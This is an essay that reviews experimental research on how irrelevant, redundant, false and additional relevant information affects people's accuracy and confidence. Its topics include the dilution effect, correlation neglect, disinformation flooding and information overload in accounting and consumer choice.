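Participants distrusted their own estimates rather than summaries in general. Among those who had asked for the old evidence, 76% preferred a correct computer-calculated estimate when one was available. When asked about cases where they had felt unsure, 72% wanted the evidence again, compared with 56% for cases where they had felt confident. The number of draws to re-read made no significant difference.

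However, their choices had no detectable relationship to accuracy. People who did better when they saw the old evidence were no more likely to ask for it than people who did worse. A judge who rereads forty reports because of a vague unease may be wasting time.

Seeing everything again does help in some situations. Kieren, Mertes and Weber (2024), in *Information Partitioning, Learning, and Beliefs*, showed people 50 price changes and asked how likely the asset was to rise in any period. One group watched the changes in batches of ten and gave an estimate after each batch, while the other saw the whole chart at once and gave a single estimate. The batch group's final errors were 28% larger because its members gave too much weight to recent changes. They also remembered less of what they had seen. In a second experiment, the gap nearly closed when people who had seen batches watched the full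 chart again and had to pick out the price at five random points before their final estimate.

The first experiment can't separate the effect of batches from the effect of giving repeated estimates, because only one group did both. But the second shows that looking again at all the evidence can undo most of the harm. This result may differ from the one with the bags of balls because the price task made people attend to the whole sequence, whereas people who looked at the balls again could still repeat an earlier mistake.

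### Sources with stated reliabilities

In most real disagreements between sources, people aren't told how reliable each source is. Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) gave participants this information in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*. On each trial, participants scrolled through six sources, each predicting that the correct colour was red or blue. A percentage above each prediction showed how often that source was right.

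Some sources were right 55% or 65% of the time, some 50%, and others only 45% or 35%. The 50% sources were worthless, but a source that is right 35% of the time is as useful as one that is right 65% of the time, as long as the person chooses the opposite answer.

The table compares two groups of 32 people. The first saw sources at 65%, 55% and 50%, and the second saw sources at 35%, 45% and 50%. Each weight shows how far, in log-odds, one more prediction from a source moved participants towards the predicted colour. A negative weight means they moved away from it.

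| Source | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 65% or 35% | 1.73 | −0.66 |
| 55% or 45% | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.28 |

For a perfect judge, the two columns would be mirror images, with zeros in the bottom row. People in the second group understood that they should bet against the 35% sources but did so only weakly, and they made almost no use of the 45% sources. They picked the colour the evidence favoured in 69% of trials, compared with 84% in the first group, although both groups had equally informative evidence.

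Both groups followed the worthless sources. In the first group, two 50% sources predicting red were almost enough to cancel one 55% source predicting blue. Ota and colleagues suggest that the worthless sources seemed reliable because the others were. Consistent with this, the worthless sources had less influence in further experiments that mixed truthful and misleading sources. But the explanation fits the second group poorly. Its other sources were all wrong more often than right, so the same effect should have led people to bet against the 50% sources, yet they still followed them. People may simply find it hard to ignore a prediction completely once they have seen it.

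People also misjudged the balance between good and mediocre sources when told how reliable each was. A 65% reliable source deserves about 3.1 times the weight of a 55% reliable one, but the first group gave it only 2.4 times the weight. The card experiments showed the same tendency towards a middle value. Order also mattered. In the researchers' fitted models, the sixth source got roughly 27% to 38% more weight than the first.

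Participants had some insight into what swayed their choices. After each choice, they rated how much the sources at one level of reliability had influenced them, and the ratings rose with the amount of evidence from those sources that supported their choice. They even reported being influenced by the 50% sources, which they had followed despite having read labels showing that these were no better than a coin toss.

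## Irrelevant and repeated signals

In the experiment by Ota and colleagues, the people who followed coin-toss sources were giving weight to irrelevant signals, which don't help predict the outcome. A redundant signal predicts the outcome but adds no new information, as when one supplier's complaint repeats another's.

Hartmann and Weißenberger point out that relevance and redundancy are independent, so a signal can be both relevant and redundant. The furniture maker's ratio of debt to assets and its ratio of debt to equity are both relevant to its survival, but the analyst can calculate either from the other, so whichever comes second is redundant. The colour of the firm's vans is irrelevant. In theory, neither a redundant nor an irrelevant signal should change a judgement that already takes account of everything else.

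### The dilution effect

In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades. People who knew only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week predicted grades far from average. Those who also learned irrelevant details, such as how many plants the student kept, predicted grades closer to average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

*Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) tested 160 undergraduates to see how irrelevant details affect their predictions of students' grades. At least 80% of students in a pretest had rated each detail as worthless for predicting grades. Most students in another group also said the details were not signs of an average student. If they had been, a more average prediction would have been justified.

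Participants read that a student called Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also read irrelevant details, for example that he was cheerful and played tennis or racquetball a few times a month. Others read further evidence about his attitude to his courses, which either supported or contradicted the study hours. Half the participants expected an interview afterwards about how they formed their impressions, while the rest knew their answers were confidential. The table shows how far, on average, their predictions of his grade were from the university average of 3.0.

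| What participants read | Confidential | Expecting an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours and irrelevant details | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours and contradicting evidence | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Hours and supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Irrelevant details cut the distance by almost half when answers were confidential, and by more than four-fifths when participants expected an interview. With an interview expected, irrelevant details such as Robert's tennis moderated the predictions nearly as much as real evidence against them did. A second task, judging whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

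Participants who expected an interview made more extreme predictions when they had extra supporting evidence, so caution can't explain why expecting an interview made dilution worse. These participants seem to have thought harder about everything they read, including irrelevant details. One took Robert's never having dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades.

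### Why irrelevant details might matter to people

One explanation for why irrelevant signals weaken people's judgements is that people average the signals they receive. In a 1975 experiment by Shanteau, participants estimated the probability that beads came from a box with 70% white and 30% red beads rather than one with the reverse proportions. After two white beads, their average estimate was 69%. It fell to 64% after they saw a white and a red bead, which cancel out, and to 61% after another such pair. The correct answer was 84% throughout. Averaging would produce this decline if people treated each uninformative pair as evidence for a probability of 50%. However, the red bead came last in both pairs, so a recency effect may account for part of the drop.

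Nisbett and colleagues proposed instead that people predict by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week resembles someone with poor grades. If the student also plays tennis and keeps plants, the resemblance is weaker, so people make a less extreme prediction. This implies that some irrelevant details should strengthen a prediction. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart concluded from two experiments that details can do this when they make the person a more typical member of the category, while details that make the person less typical weaken the prediction.

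The kind of irrelevant detail also matters. In *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward Individual Group Members*, Fein and Hilton (1992) studied how closely people's attitudes to a political party matched their intention to vote for one of its candidates. Irrelevant information about the candidate weakened this match more when it was the kind that is usually informative. Likewise, an analyst might find it easier to ignore the colour of a company's vans than a meaningless change in an accounting ratio.

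### The objection from ordinary conversation

People normally mention things because they matter. A participant who hears that Robert plays tennis may reasonably assume that the experimenter mentioned it for a reason. In that case, giving the detail some weight is a sensible reading of the question rather than an error.

Tetlock and Boettger told participants that they might not find the information useful, and that they should predict a 3.0 if they found none of it useful. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because the participants who showed the most dilution expected to have to explain how they had used the information, which could easily have suggested that they were supposed to use it.

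Igou and Bless tested the objection directly in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), using positive or negative information about a product. Irrelevant information diluted people's judgements as usual, but not when they had reason to question whether everything they were told was relevant. Kemmelmeier reanalysed the same data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007), found at best weak support for the conversational explanation, and argued that the effect comes from people's motives. A reply, *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), defended the original conclusion and criticised the alternative. *The dilution effect* reports later experiments on witness testimony that kept conversational cues to a minimum and still found dilution. Conversation may well contribute to the effect, but it probably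 doesn't fully explain it.

### Is it really an error of dilution?

Most of these experiments compare a judgement based on good evidence alone with one based on good evidence plus irrelevant information, and assume that the first is right. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* describes a test of this assumption, in which participants judged simple perceptual stimuli and stated likelihood ratios that the researchers could compare with the true values. Participants judged the mixed evidence accurately but overestimated the good evidence when it appeared alone. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, reached the same conclusion from five experiments and traced the error to how people judge missing evidence.

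If that holds for Robert, people who know only that he studies 31 hours a week may imagine the rest of a model student. Irrelevant details, such as his tennis and cheerfulness, would leave them less to imagine and so make their prediction more sensible. But the irrelevant information can't have improved judgement with Shanteau's beads, because people were already too cautious after two white ones and the uninformative pairs moved them further from the right answer.

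There is also some doubt about whether the original effect exists. In *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020) cited decades of research showing that irrelevant information harms decisions. But in a preregistered study, *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) gave 796 people the grade prediction task with a range of irrelevant details and found no dilution. By comparison, Tetlock and Boettger's basic result for grades, without the interview, came from 40 students.

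The failed replication is strong evidence against dilution in grade predictions, the best-known example of the effect. It is weaker evidence against dilution in judgements about beads or testimony, and researchers continue to report the effect elsewhere. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025), for example, reports it in judgements of moral character.

### Irrelevant information and accuracy

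Robert is fictional, so nobody can check whether a diluted prediction of his grades is less accurate. Two experiments published in 2024 used a task with correct answers, in which participants watched a flickering grid of blue, orange and white pixels and decided whether it contained more blue or more orange. The white pixels were irrelevant, and participants seem unlikely to have mistaken them for a hint.

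In one version, the experimenters kept the number of coloured pixels the same and added white ones, up to half of the grid. Participants gave 59% of their answers with high confidence when there were no white pixels, but only 31% when half of the grid was white. They also became worse at telling the two kinds of grid apart, although in the first experiment, with 47 people, making one-sixth of the grid white did not impair this ability. In a second experiment, with 20 people and no confidence ratings, accuracy again fell as the number of white pixels increased.

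The experiments tested a model, proposed by Baranski and Petrusic in 1998, in which people keep a tally of the evidence for each of two answers and a third tally of evidence that favours neither. If the third tally fills up first, they guess. More irrelevant evidence should therefore produce more guesses, and faster ones. As predicted, quick answers lost more accuracy than slow answers as the number of white pixels increased. But the experiments can't rule out that the white pixels simply made the colours harder to see. An analyst reading a report has no trouble seeing the words, though picking out the useful lines from a long report may be similarly difficult.

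### Redundant data in accounting experiments

Accounting researchers have found conflicting effects of surplus data on financial judgements. According to Hartmann and Weißenberger, Belkaoui found in 1984 that redundant data made people more accurate, while Rakoto found in 2005 that it made them less accurate. Umanath and Vessey found no clear effect in 1994. Rakoto also found that irrelevant data had no significant effect, whereas Iselin found in 1993 that it reduced accuracy.

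Part of the conflict comes from how the cues are labelled. Iselin counted a cue as surplus if it correlated at 0.85 or higher with another cue. This criterion identifies redundant cues, and a cue that closely tracks a relevant one is itself relevant. Iselin's result therefore belongs with Rakoto's finding on redundant data and does not contradict the finding on irrelevant data.

That leaves Belkaoui as the exception. Hartmann and Weißenberger tentatively suggest that the tasks explain the difference. Belkaoui gave people a few more financial ratios, whereas Rakoto started with more ratios and then added whole financial statements. Someone can read an extra ratio in seconds, but has to search a financial statement for what matters. Rakoto also scored people against the output of a statistical model, so "less accurate" in that study means further from the model's answer.

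Redundant data can help, even though it adds little new information. If two cues each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.85 with each other, then by the formula for correlated cues, using both raises the best possible correlation only from 0.30 to 0.31. The benefit more likely comes from how people read. An analyst who skips or misunderstands one ratio can still pick up the same information from another. This works when there is little data to read, but in a larger set the duplicates make everything else harder to find. Even in Belkaoui's study, people took longer and became more overconfident with the extra ratios.

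### When advice repeats what people know

Whether information is redundant also depends on what the reader already knows. Min Zheng and colleagues asked 1,718 people how a new student could avoid gaining weight while still having fun with her friends. Reynolds (2020), in *Having too much information can lead us to make worse decisions*, reports that 88.8% of those given no extra information chose the correct answer, a healthy diet. Of those who first read an explanation of how diet and exercise affect weight, 82.7% were correct, as were 80.1% of those shown a simple diagram of the same causes and effects.

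A second experiment asked how someone with type 2 diabetes should manage the condition. The correct answer was to choose a healthier dinner and go cycling, and the other options were to carry on as normal or to walk more. Without a diagram, people with and without diabetes did about equally well. A diagram showing the effects of diet and exercise raised accuracy to 86.6% among people without diabetes but lowered it to 50% among people with diabetes.

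When there was no diagram, the patients gave the "correct" answer about as often as everyone else, so their experience alone can't explain why they did worse with one. They may have been thinking of what works for them, and the answer may have been too simple, but both would also have applied without the diagram. Zheng and colleagues think that people interpret new information through their existing beliefs, and that the information can make them lose confidence and second-guess a correct answer. In a final experiment, diagrams again reduced accuracy on familiar topics but helped with invented ones, such as mind reading by aliens.

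These diagrams were true and relevant, but presumably contained little that was new to many of the patients, so they should not have changed those patients' answers. Perhaps the patients made the same assumption as in the conversational account of dilution, and took the diagram as a hint that the obvious answer was wrong.

### One report in five outlets

Redundancy is easy to miss when the copies look like separate sources. Suppose a news agency reports that the furniture maker has missed a loan payment, and five outlets run the story. Such a report is three times as likely if the firm is going to fail as if it will survive. If the chance of failure was 50% beforehand, the report raises it to 75%. An analyst who treats the five stories as independent multiplies the odds by 3 five times, a factor of 243, and arrives at 99.6%. If the chance was only 2% beforehand, the report raises it to about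 6%, but the same mistake gives 83%.

Economists use the term correlation neglect for the failure to allow for the overlap between signals that share a source. Enke and Zimmermann found in experiments published in 2019 that many people make this error.

Averaging only partly protects against repeated signals. If all five outlets repeat the same estimate that the firm will lose $10 million, their average is still $10 million. But if the firm's banker independently estimates a loss of $4 million, averaging all six figures gives the repeated estimate five times the weight of the banker's. The result is $9 million, while the average of the two independent estimates is $7 million.

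Outlets sometimes add information of their own. If each had checked the story with its own contact at the bank, the five reports would be worth more than one, though still less than five independent ones. The analyst needs to know where each outlet got its information, and headlines seldom make that clear.

### Flooding

Someone who wants to hide a true signal can surround it with false ones. Szegőfi, Altay and Heintz (2026), in *‘Flooding’ using disinformation*, define flooding as adding many claims that are inconsistent with an accurate one, and often with each other. The aim is to leave people too confused to believe the truth, whether or not they believe any particular falsehood. The researchers expected people to see a tangled debate, decide it would take too much effort to work out, and stop updating their beliefs.

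In the study, 2,607 Americans saw a mock social media feed about either sunscreen or genetically modified (GM) crops. The control feed had one accurate post and one inaccurate post, while the flooded feed had one accurate post and five inaccurate ones. Accurate posts always came from people with relevant expertise, such as dermatologists, and inaccurate ones came from people without it, such as lifestyle coaches. Participants then rated one accurate and one inaccurate post on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "I don't know".

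| Average rating | Control feed | Flooded feed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen, accurate post | 5.22 | 5.01 |
| Sunscreen, inaccurate post | 3.70 | 3.94 |
| GM crops, accurate post | 4.71 | 4.55 |
| GM crops, inaccurate post | 4.09 | 4.21 |

For sunscreen, both ratings moved towards "I don't know", and the gap between true and false posts shrank by about 30%. Each shift was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. For GM crops, neither change was statistically significant. On both topics, people who saw the flooded feed found it harder to figure out what was going on.

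Attitudes to the topics themselves moved in opposite directions. As predicted, people who saw the flooded feed on GM crops thought the crops were less safe, both to eat and for the environment. But the flooded group for sunscreen became slightly more favourable towards it than the control group, even though they trusted the accurate post less. Szegőfi and colleagues speculate that flooding works better on topics that people already consider contested, and that false claims about a settled topic may arouse interest instead of confusion. They couldn't test this with only two topics.

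The design also doesn't show how much of the effect is due to overload. The flooded feed had three times as many posts, but a much larger share of them were inaccurate. Even a person with unlimited processing capacity who gave each post some weight would have trusted the accurate one less after reading five others that cast doubt on it. A feed with three accurate and three inaccurate posts would have separated the two explanations, because it would have matched the flooded feed in load and the control in balance.

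## How accuracy changes as signals are added

Irrelevant, repeated and false signals can mislead people. Less obviously, people could also do worse when they get more signals that are true and relevant, although an ideal judge would not expect to do worse with them. Researchers have looked for this decline since the 1970s, and whether they find it depends a good deal on what they count as a right answer.

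### Brands and the role of chance

In 1974 the consumer researchers Jacob Jacoby, Donald Speller and Carol Kohn asked people to choose among 4, 8 or 12 brands of detergent, with 2, 4 or 6 facts about each brand. They counted a choice as correct if it was the brand closest to the ideal the person had described. They measured load as the number of brands multiplied by the number of facts per brand, and concluded that people chose worse once load passed a certain level. The results of a follow-up with 192 housewives, reported in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (Jacoby et al., 1974), tended to confirm a limit on how much information consumers can use.

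J. Edward Russo, William Wilkie and John Summers objected that this measure of load mixed the number of facts about each brand with the number of brands. Another fact about each brand gives shoppers another signal on the same question, whereas another brand makes the question harder by adding a wrong answer. The table shows how often two hypothetical shoppers would pick the best brand. One always guesses, while the other knows the best brand half the time and guesses the rest.

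| Number of brands | Always guesses | Knows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 8 | 13% | 56% |
| 12 | 8% | 54% |

The second shopper's score falls by about eight points between 4 brands and 12, with no change in what the shopper knows. One correction is to calculate how far a score lies between chance and perfection. With n brands, this is:

corrected score = (share correct − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

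If people choose correctly 50% of the time with 4 brands and 40% with 12, the raw score falls, but the score corrected for guessing rises slightly, from 33% to 35%.

Even a corrected score can make large sets look worse than they are, because it treats every choice except the best as a failure. With 12 brands, the second best is usually close to the best. Suppose the brands' true values follow a bell curve and a shopper's estimates correlate 0.8 with them. The brand the shopper picks will be, on average, 0.8 standard deviations better than a typical brand if there are 4 to choose from and 1.3 if there are 12, even though the shopper finds the very best brand less often among 12.

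Russo's reply, *More Information Is Better*, argued that people chose better with more facts per brand when the number of brands stayed the same. In 1982 Malhotra reported overload when people had 10 to 25 alternatives, a result open to the same objection about chance, but also when they had information on 15 to 25 attributes. *Consumer Choice and Information* (Grether and Wilde, 1984) found that people were quite good at screening out irrelevant information. The quality of their choices depended on how many attributes mattered to them, and there was only weak evidence of overload when people had information on many attributes that all mattered. So a shopper given 25 facts per brand may have fairly little to process if only 4 of them matter.

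### Iselin's three curves

The accounting researcher Errol Iselin offered a way to think about these results in 1996. As Hartmann and Weißenberger describe it, Iselin drew three curves of decision quality against the number of cues:

- Relevant cues reduce uncertainty, so quality rises and then levels off as each new cue has less to add.
- Relevant cues also take effort to process. Leaving aside what they tell the judge, quality falls once the load exceeds the judge's processing capacity.
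- Irrelevant cues tell the judge nothing but still need filtering out, so quality falls from the first one.

When an experiment adds relevant cues, the change in accuracy reflects both the added information and the added difficulty of using it. Accuracy peaks when the confusion from one more cue would lower accuracy as much as its information would raise it. In the lens model, the added information raises the best possible correlation, while the added difficulty shows up as poorer matching or consistency.

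Researchers can also design a task that mostly shows the burden of extra information. Suppose people have to find the cheapest of several suppliers, each charging several separate fees. They will probably make more mistakes with 16 fees per supplier than with 8, but the extra fees only make the sum longer and don't give them more evidence about the original question.

### The accounting experiments

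In 1980, Cornelius Casey used a more natural task, asking loan officers to predict bankruptcies. Their predictions became somewhat more accurate when they were given balance sheets and income statements in addition to a set of financial ratios. Adding the notes to the accounts gave them more to read but did not improve accuracy further. This looks like the levelling-off in Iselin's first curve.

Keasey and Watson (1986) found that more information made no significant difference to predictions of company failure. In a study of performance reports, by contrast, Shields (1983) found that accuracy rose and then fell as information was added. However, Shields measured accuracy against experts' judgements, so the fall shows people moving away from expert opinion, not necessarily from the truth.

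In two of the more careful experiments, Iselin distinguished between adding a new kind of measure, such as operating profit alongside sales, and adding another year's figures for a measure people already had. The 1988 experiment used a structured task, one with a definite procedure that leads to a correct answer. Extra relevant cues made people slower and less accurate. The 1989 experiment used an unstructured task and scored people by their profit in a business simulation. More varied information again made them slower but had no significant effect on their profits.

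One would expect this difference if the structured task mostly measured the burden. Hartmann and Weißenberger class that task as one in which people need every cue to reach the best solution. Alternatively, profit in a simulation may be a noisier score, which would have made a real decline harder to detect.

Hirsch and Volnhals (2012) also used a structured task and reported the classic inverted U. But Hartmann and Weißenberger point out in a note that participants could not reach the best solution until the researchers added more cues. In the supplier example, this is like telling people only four of the eight fees. Their answers will improve when they learn the other four, whatever their processing capacity. The design therefore guaranteed the rising half of the curve, so only the fall after the peak is evidence about overload.

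Hartmann and Weißenberger sorted the accuracy results by the kind of information researchers added. The table counts the results for each kind, and studies that tested more than one kind appear more than once.

| Information added | Rise | Fall | Inverted U | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant cues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cues of unspecified kind | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same data in finer detail | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
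| Redundant cues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant cues | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **6** | **3** | **9** |

Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy tends to fall once information load passes a certain level, but that splitting the same data into finer detail has little or no effect. They rate the evidence for the fall as fairly weak, one step below their category for a clear link.

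The top two rows matter most here because most studies in this field added relevant information, even when they did not label it as relevant. Six of the twelve results in those rows include a fall in accuracy at some load. These include Hirsch and Volnhals's partly built-in curve, Shields's comparison with experts, and a non-experimental study of working financial analysts. The other six include Casey's limited improvement and a rise that Stocks and Harrell (1995) found only for groups. The count also treats tiny and large effects equally. It supports the claim that relevant information can reduce accuracy, but not the claim that it usually does.

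None of the studies in the review manipulated the bias of signals (how far they err in one direction) or their reliability (how much random error they contain), and none explicitly tested the effect of the order in which people saw them. Real analysts have to deal with optimistic managers and careless informants as well as long lists of ratios. Ota and colleagues did vary reliability, in the experiment with stated percentages, but always with six sources. Whether people become worse at discounting unreliable sources when they have thirty is still an open question.

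### Signals of known strength

One experiment avoids several of these problems because the researchers fixed how accurate each signal was. Sanjurjo (2009) reports it in *Essays in Decision Making Under Cognitive Load* as joint work with Peter Katuščák. They asked 176 students to price a share that would be worth $100 in a year if the company did well and $0 if it did poorly. Both outcomes were equally likely at the start. The students saw three, six or nine independent signals, split equally among signals about the company, the economy and the industry. Each signal was either "strong" or "weak". Company signals were correct 65% of the time, economy signals 60% and industry signals 55%. Students earned more the closer their price was to the one implied by Bayes' theorem.

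Students' prices were further from the correct ones when there were more signals. This doesn't necessarily mean they were overloaded, because with more signals the correct price is usually further from $50, which leaves more room for error. Suppose a student always gives signals half their proper weight in log-odds. With good news about the company and the economy and bad news about the industry, the correct price is $70 and the student says $60. With three signals of each kind, all pointing the same way as before, the correct price is $92 and the student says $77. The error grows from about $9 to $15, although the student uses each signal as well as before and is now closer to the truth about the company.

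Sanjurjo therefore also estimated how much of the available information went into the students' prices. In the full data, students used more information as the load grew, so this measure showed no sign of overload. Without the most extreme 4% of prices, the amount they used levelled off between six and nine signals. Students also shifted weight towards the strongest signals, more than the signals' strength justified.

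Dropping extreme prices makes sense because a price of $99 implies odds of 99 to 1 and a price of $99.90 implies odds of 999 to 1, so a few such answers can dominate an analysis based on odds. Still, the main finding depends on dropping them, and even in the trimmed data, students with nine signals used about as much information as students with six. The shift towards strong signals goes against the idea, suggested by the shading model, that a heavier load makes people treat strong and weak signals more alike. Students short of capacity may have started with the company signals, which they knew to be the best.

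### Choosing a source from a long list

People often have to choose a source before they can use its signal. Amelio (2023), in *Can Information Be Too Much?*, studied whether having more sources to choose from makes people worse at choosing one and at using the information it provides.

The theory treats a person as an automaton, which has a limited number of memory states and moves between them as information comes in. Someone who always picks the best source from a list of L needs L − 1 states to keep track of the best one so far, while someone who satisfices, taking the first source that is good enough, needs only one state however long the list is. Holding beliefs also uses some of the same limited set of states.

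Suppose a person has four states and a list of three sources. Finding the best source uses two states and leaves two for beliefs, so the person can think only "A is more likely" or "B is more likely". Satisficing uses one state and leaves three, so the person can also think "A and B are equally likely". A longer list should therefore make people more likely to satisfice, and those who still try to find the best source should have cruder beliefs.

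In the online experiment, each participant chose a source nine times, three times each from lists of 10, 20 and 40. A table for each source showed how often it was correct when the answer was A and when it was B. Participants could see only one table at a time, by moving the cursor over it. Every list had one source that was more accurate than all the others in both cases. The chosen source then reported A or B. Participants also learned the starting odds and stated how likely each answer was.

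Participants picked the best source about 70% of the time from lists of 10 and about 55% of the time from lists of 40. The drop is 18 percentage points in Amelio's regressions. Random guessing can't explain much of it, because the probability of picking the best source at random falls only from 10% to 2.5%.

Amelio checked whether long lists were confusing in themselves by asking a separate group to take the first source that met a stated standard. Their success did not fall as lists grew, so the sight of a long list isn't enough to cause errors. But these people could stop reading once they found a qualifying source, so a longer list did not necessarily give them more to read. The comparison therefore can't show whether the other participants ran out of memory or just got tired of checking.

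Amelio also reports that the chosen source was on average about fourth in the list for both 20 and 40 sources, and takes this as a sign of satisficing. The figure for 40 sources is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the best source is equally likely to be anywhere in the list and people find it 55% of the time, the average position of their choices must be at least about seven. The evidence for a change of strategy is therefore weaker than the evidence that people missed the best source more often.

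### Did the longer lists damage beliefs?

The other main result is that participants updated their beliefs less accurately after choosing from a longer list. Amelio puts the loss at about 7%, but the regression estimates imply a smaller one, about 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, when the list grows from 10 sources to 40. Participants who chose a better source from a given list also updated less accurately, as the theory predicts if careful choosing uses up memory.

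Both results have another possible explanation, and the same problem affects errors in the share-pricing experiment. Amelio deliberately put better sources in the longer lists, where the most accurate source could be right up to 80% of the time, compared with 70% in the shortest. People should change their beliefs more in response to better sources. Starting from even odds, a person who gives every signal half its proper weight will say 60% after a report from a 70% source and 67% after a report from an 80% source, which are errors of 10 and 13 points. That difference is about the size of the effect Amelio found, and it can occur without any loss of memory. Comparing people who received equally accurate signals after reading lists of different lengths would separate the two explanations.

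Participants were not detectably more likely to favour the correct answer after choosing from longer lists, even though they ended up with better sources. Amelio suggests that the extra mental load cancelled out the benefit. However, the possible benefit was small, because participants also knew the starting odds, which ranged from 10% to 90% and were often enough to decide the answer without a source. A perfect judge would favour the correct answer in about 77% of rounds if the best source is right 70% of the time, and in about 82% if it is right 80% of the time, a gain of five points. Amelio's estimates of the actual change are equivalent to gains of roughly 3 to 6 points, but their margins of error are too wide to distinguish them from zero or from the full five points.

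The experiment provides fairly good evidence that people are less likely to find the best source in a longer list. It provides weaker evidence about overload from conflicting signals, because each participant received only one signal per question.

### When people gather more information

In the experiments described so far, the researchers set how much information people received. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) let people choose how much to gather, and found that those who gathered more were usually more accurate.

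In the first study, 183 people saw a screen of scattered objects, such as balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time. They could look as often as they liked before saying which type was most common. They looked 5.7 times on average, and those who looked more often were more accurate (a correlation of 0.42). People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to look for and weigh evidence against one's own view, tended to look more often, which largely explained their greater accuracy.

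People who look more often might answer better because they are more conscientious, rather than because the extra looks help. In a second study, Haran and colleagues therefore randomly assigned 220 people to two, five or eight looks. Participants were right 61% of the time with two looks, 72% with five and 71% with eight, so increasing the number from two to five helped, but increasing it to eight made little difference. Haran and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have prevented a further gain.

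Each look gave people another sample of the same kind of evidence, which is easier to combine than a set of conflicting reports. In the third study, which is closer to forecasting, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games. They could request up to ten facts about each game, such as the teams' records and injuries, but requested only about two per game. People who requested more facts were more accurate on the six games won by the team with the better record (a correlation of 0.31), but less accurate on the four upsets (−0.50).

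The facts generally favoured the team with the better record, so people who read more of them were more likely to pick that team and were more often wrong when it lost. These errors are not evidence of overload, because nobody could have known beforehand which games would be upsets. Four upsets in ten was about normal for the league. Following the facts was still sensible, since someone who always chose the team with the better record would have been right 60% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the participants.

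These studies show that people who control how much information they receive often stop well before it overwhelms them. An analyst who has to read everything in a file can't avoid overload by stopping early.

### Evidence from choice overload

The best-known evidence that more can be worse comes from studies that varied the number of options people had, not the number of signals. In Iyengar and Lepper (2000), shoppers at a grocery store passed a tasting table with either 6 or 24 jams. About 30% of those who stopped at the small display later bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who stopped at the large one.

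Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined that result with others, covering 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. On average, the larger set had 34 options and the smaller one 7. The mean effect of the larger set was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so on average it did essentially no harm. A repeat of the jam study in a German supermarket also found no harm.

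Results differed greatly between studies. People who knew the products well or had clear preferences tended to benefit from more options. Journal articles reported more harm than unpublished work, which suggests that studies finding overload were easier to publish. Scheibehenne and colleagues looked for an inverted U, in which a moderate increase in options would help and a large one would hurt, but the best-fitting curve explained only 2% of the variation in results.

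In a later meta-analysis of 99 results, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that overload did occur reliably once they allowed for four conditions: how complex the set of options was, how difficult the task was, how unsure people were of their preferences, and what they were trying to achieve. The two analyses are compatible, because the average effect can be close to zero if more options help some people and harm others.

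Neither meta-analysis can settle whether more signals make judgements less accurate, because most of the experiments measured whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were, not whether they chose correctly. Studies of choices with measurable values come closer to testing this. *The Influence of Search Behavior on Perception and Decision-Making* (Cao, 2025) reports a study of 130 people in which quickly sampling many options made their search more efficient, but the advantage shrank once there were more than a certain number of options. That study still increased the load by adding options to compare, as Jacoby's did with brands.

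### What the designs can and cannot show

A significant fall in accuracy shows that people can do worse on a particular task when they have more information. An experiment can show that the extra signals caused the fall only if it keeps the question, the number of possible answers and the cases the same. Many of the studies that found a fall changed at least one of these. It also helps to score people by how often they are right or how good their choices are, because their judgements can improve while moving further from a Bayesian answer.

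Finding no drop in accuracy is weak evidence that people can handle the extra signals, partly because the experiments are often small. Suppose 30 people each judge 20 firms using six ratios, and another 30 judge the same firms using twelve. If about 70% of their predictions are right and individual skill varies by around ten percentage points, the experiment will miss a true drop of five points about seven times in ten. Accuracy can also stay level while people use the signals less well, as may have happened in a well-known study of horse-race forecasters.

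Time also makes null results harder to interpret. Only a few of the accounting experiments limited how long people could take, and in most of the experiments that recorded time, people with more cues took longer. They may have protected their accuracy by working more slowly, which an analyst with a tight deadline can't do. Under the time-based definition of overload, many of these participants were never overloaded.

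## How confidence changes as signals are added

Extra signals can make people more sure of a judgement without making it more accurate. The best-known example is a study of eight experienced horse-race handicappers, which the psychologist Paul Slovic presented to investment researchers in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes the design. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they would most want from a list of 88, which included the jockey's record and the weight a horse would carry. They then forecast 40 past races from real data that did not identify the horses. For each race, they saw their 5 variables first, then 10, 20 and 40, and at each stage they ranked the top five horses and stated their confidence.

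Collins reports in *Additional information* that, with 5 variables, the handicappers picked the winner an average of 17% of the time and expected to do so 19% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time, since each race had ten horses. Their confidence rose to 24% with 10 variables and to over 30% with 40, but they still picked only 17% of the winners.

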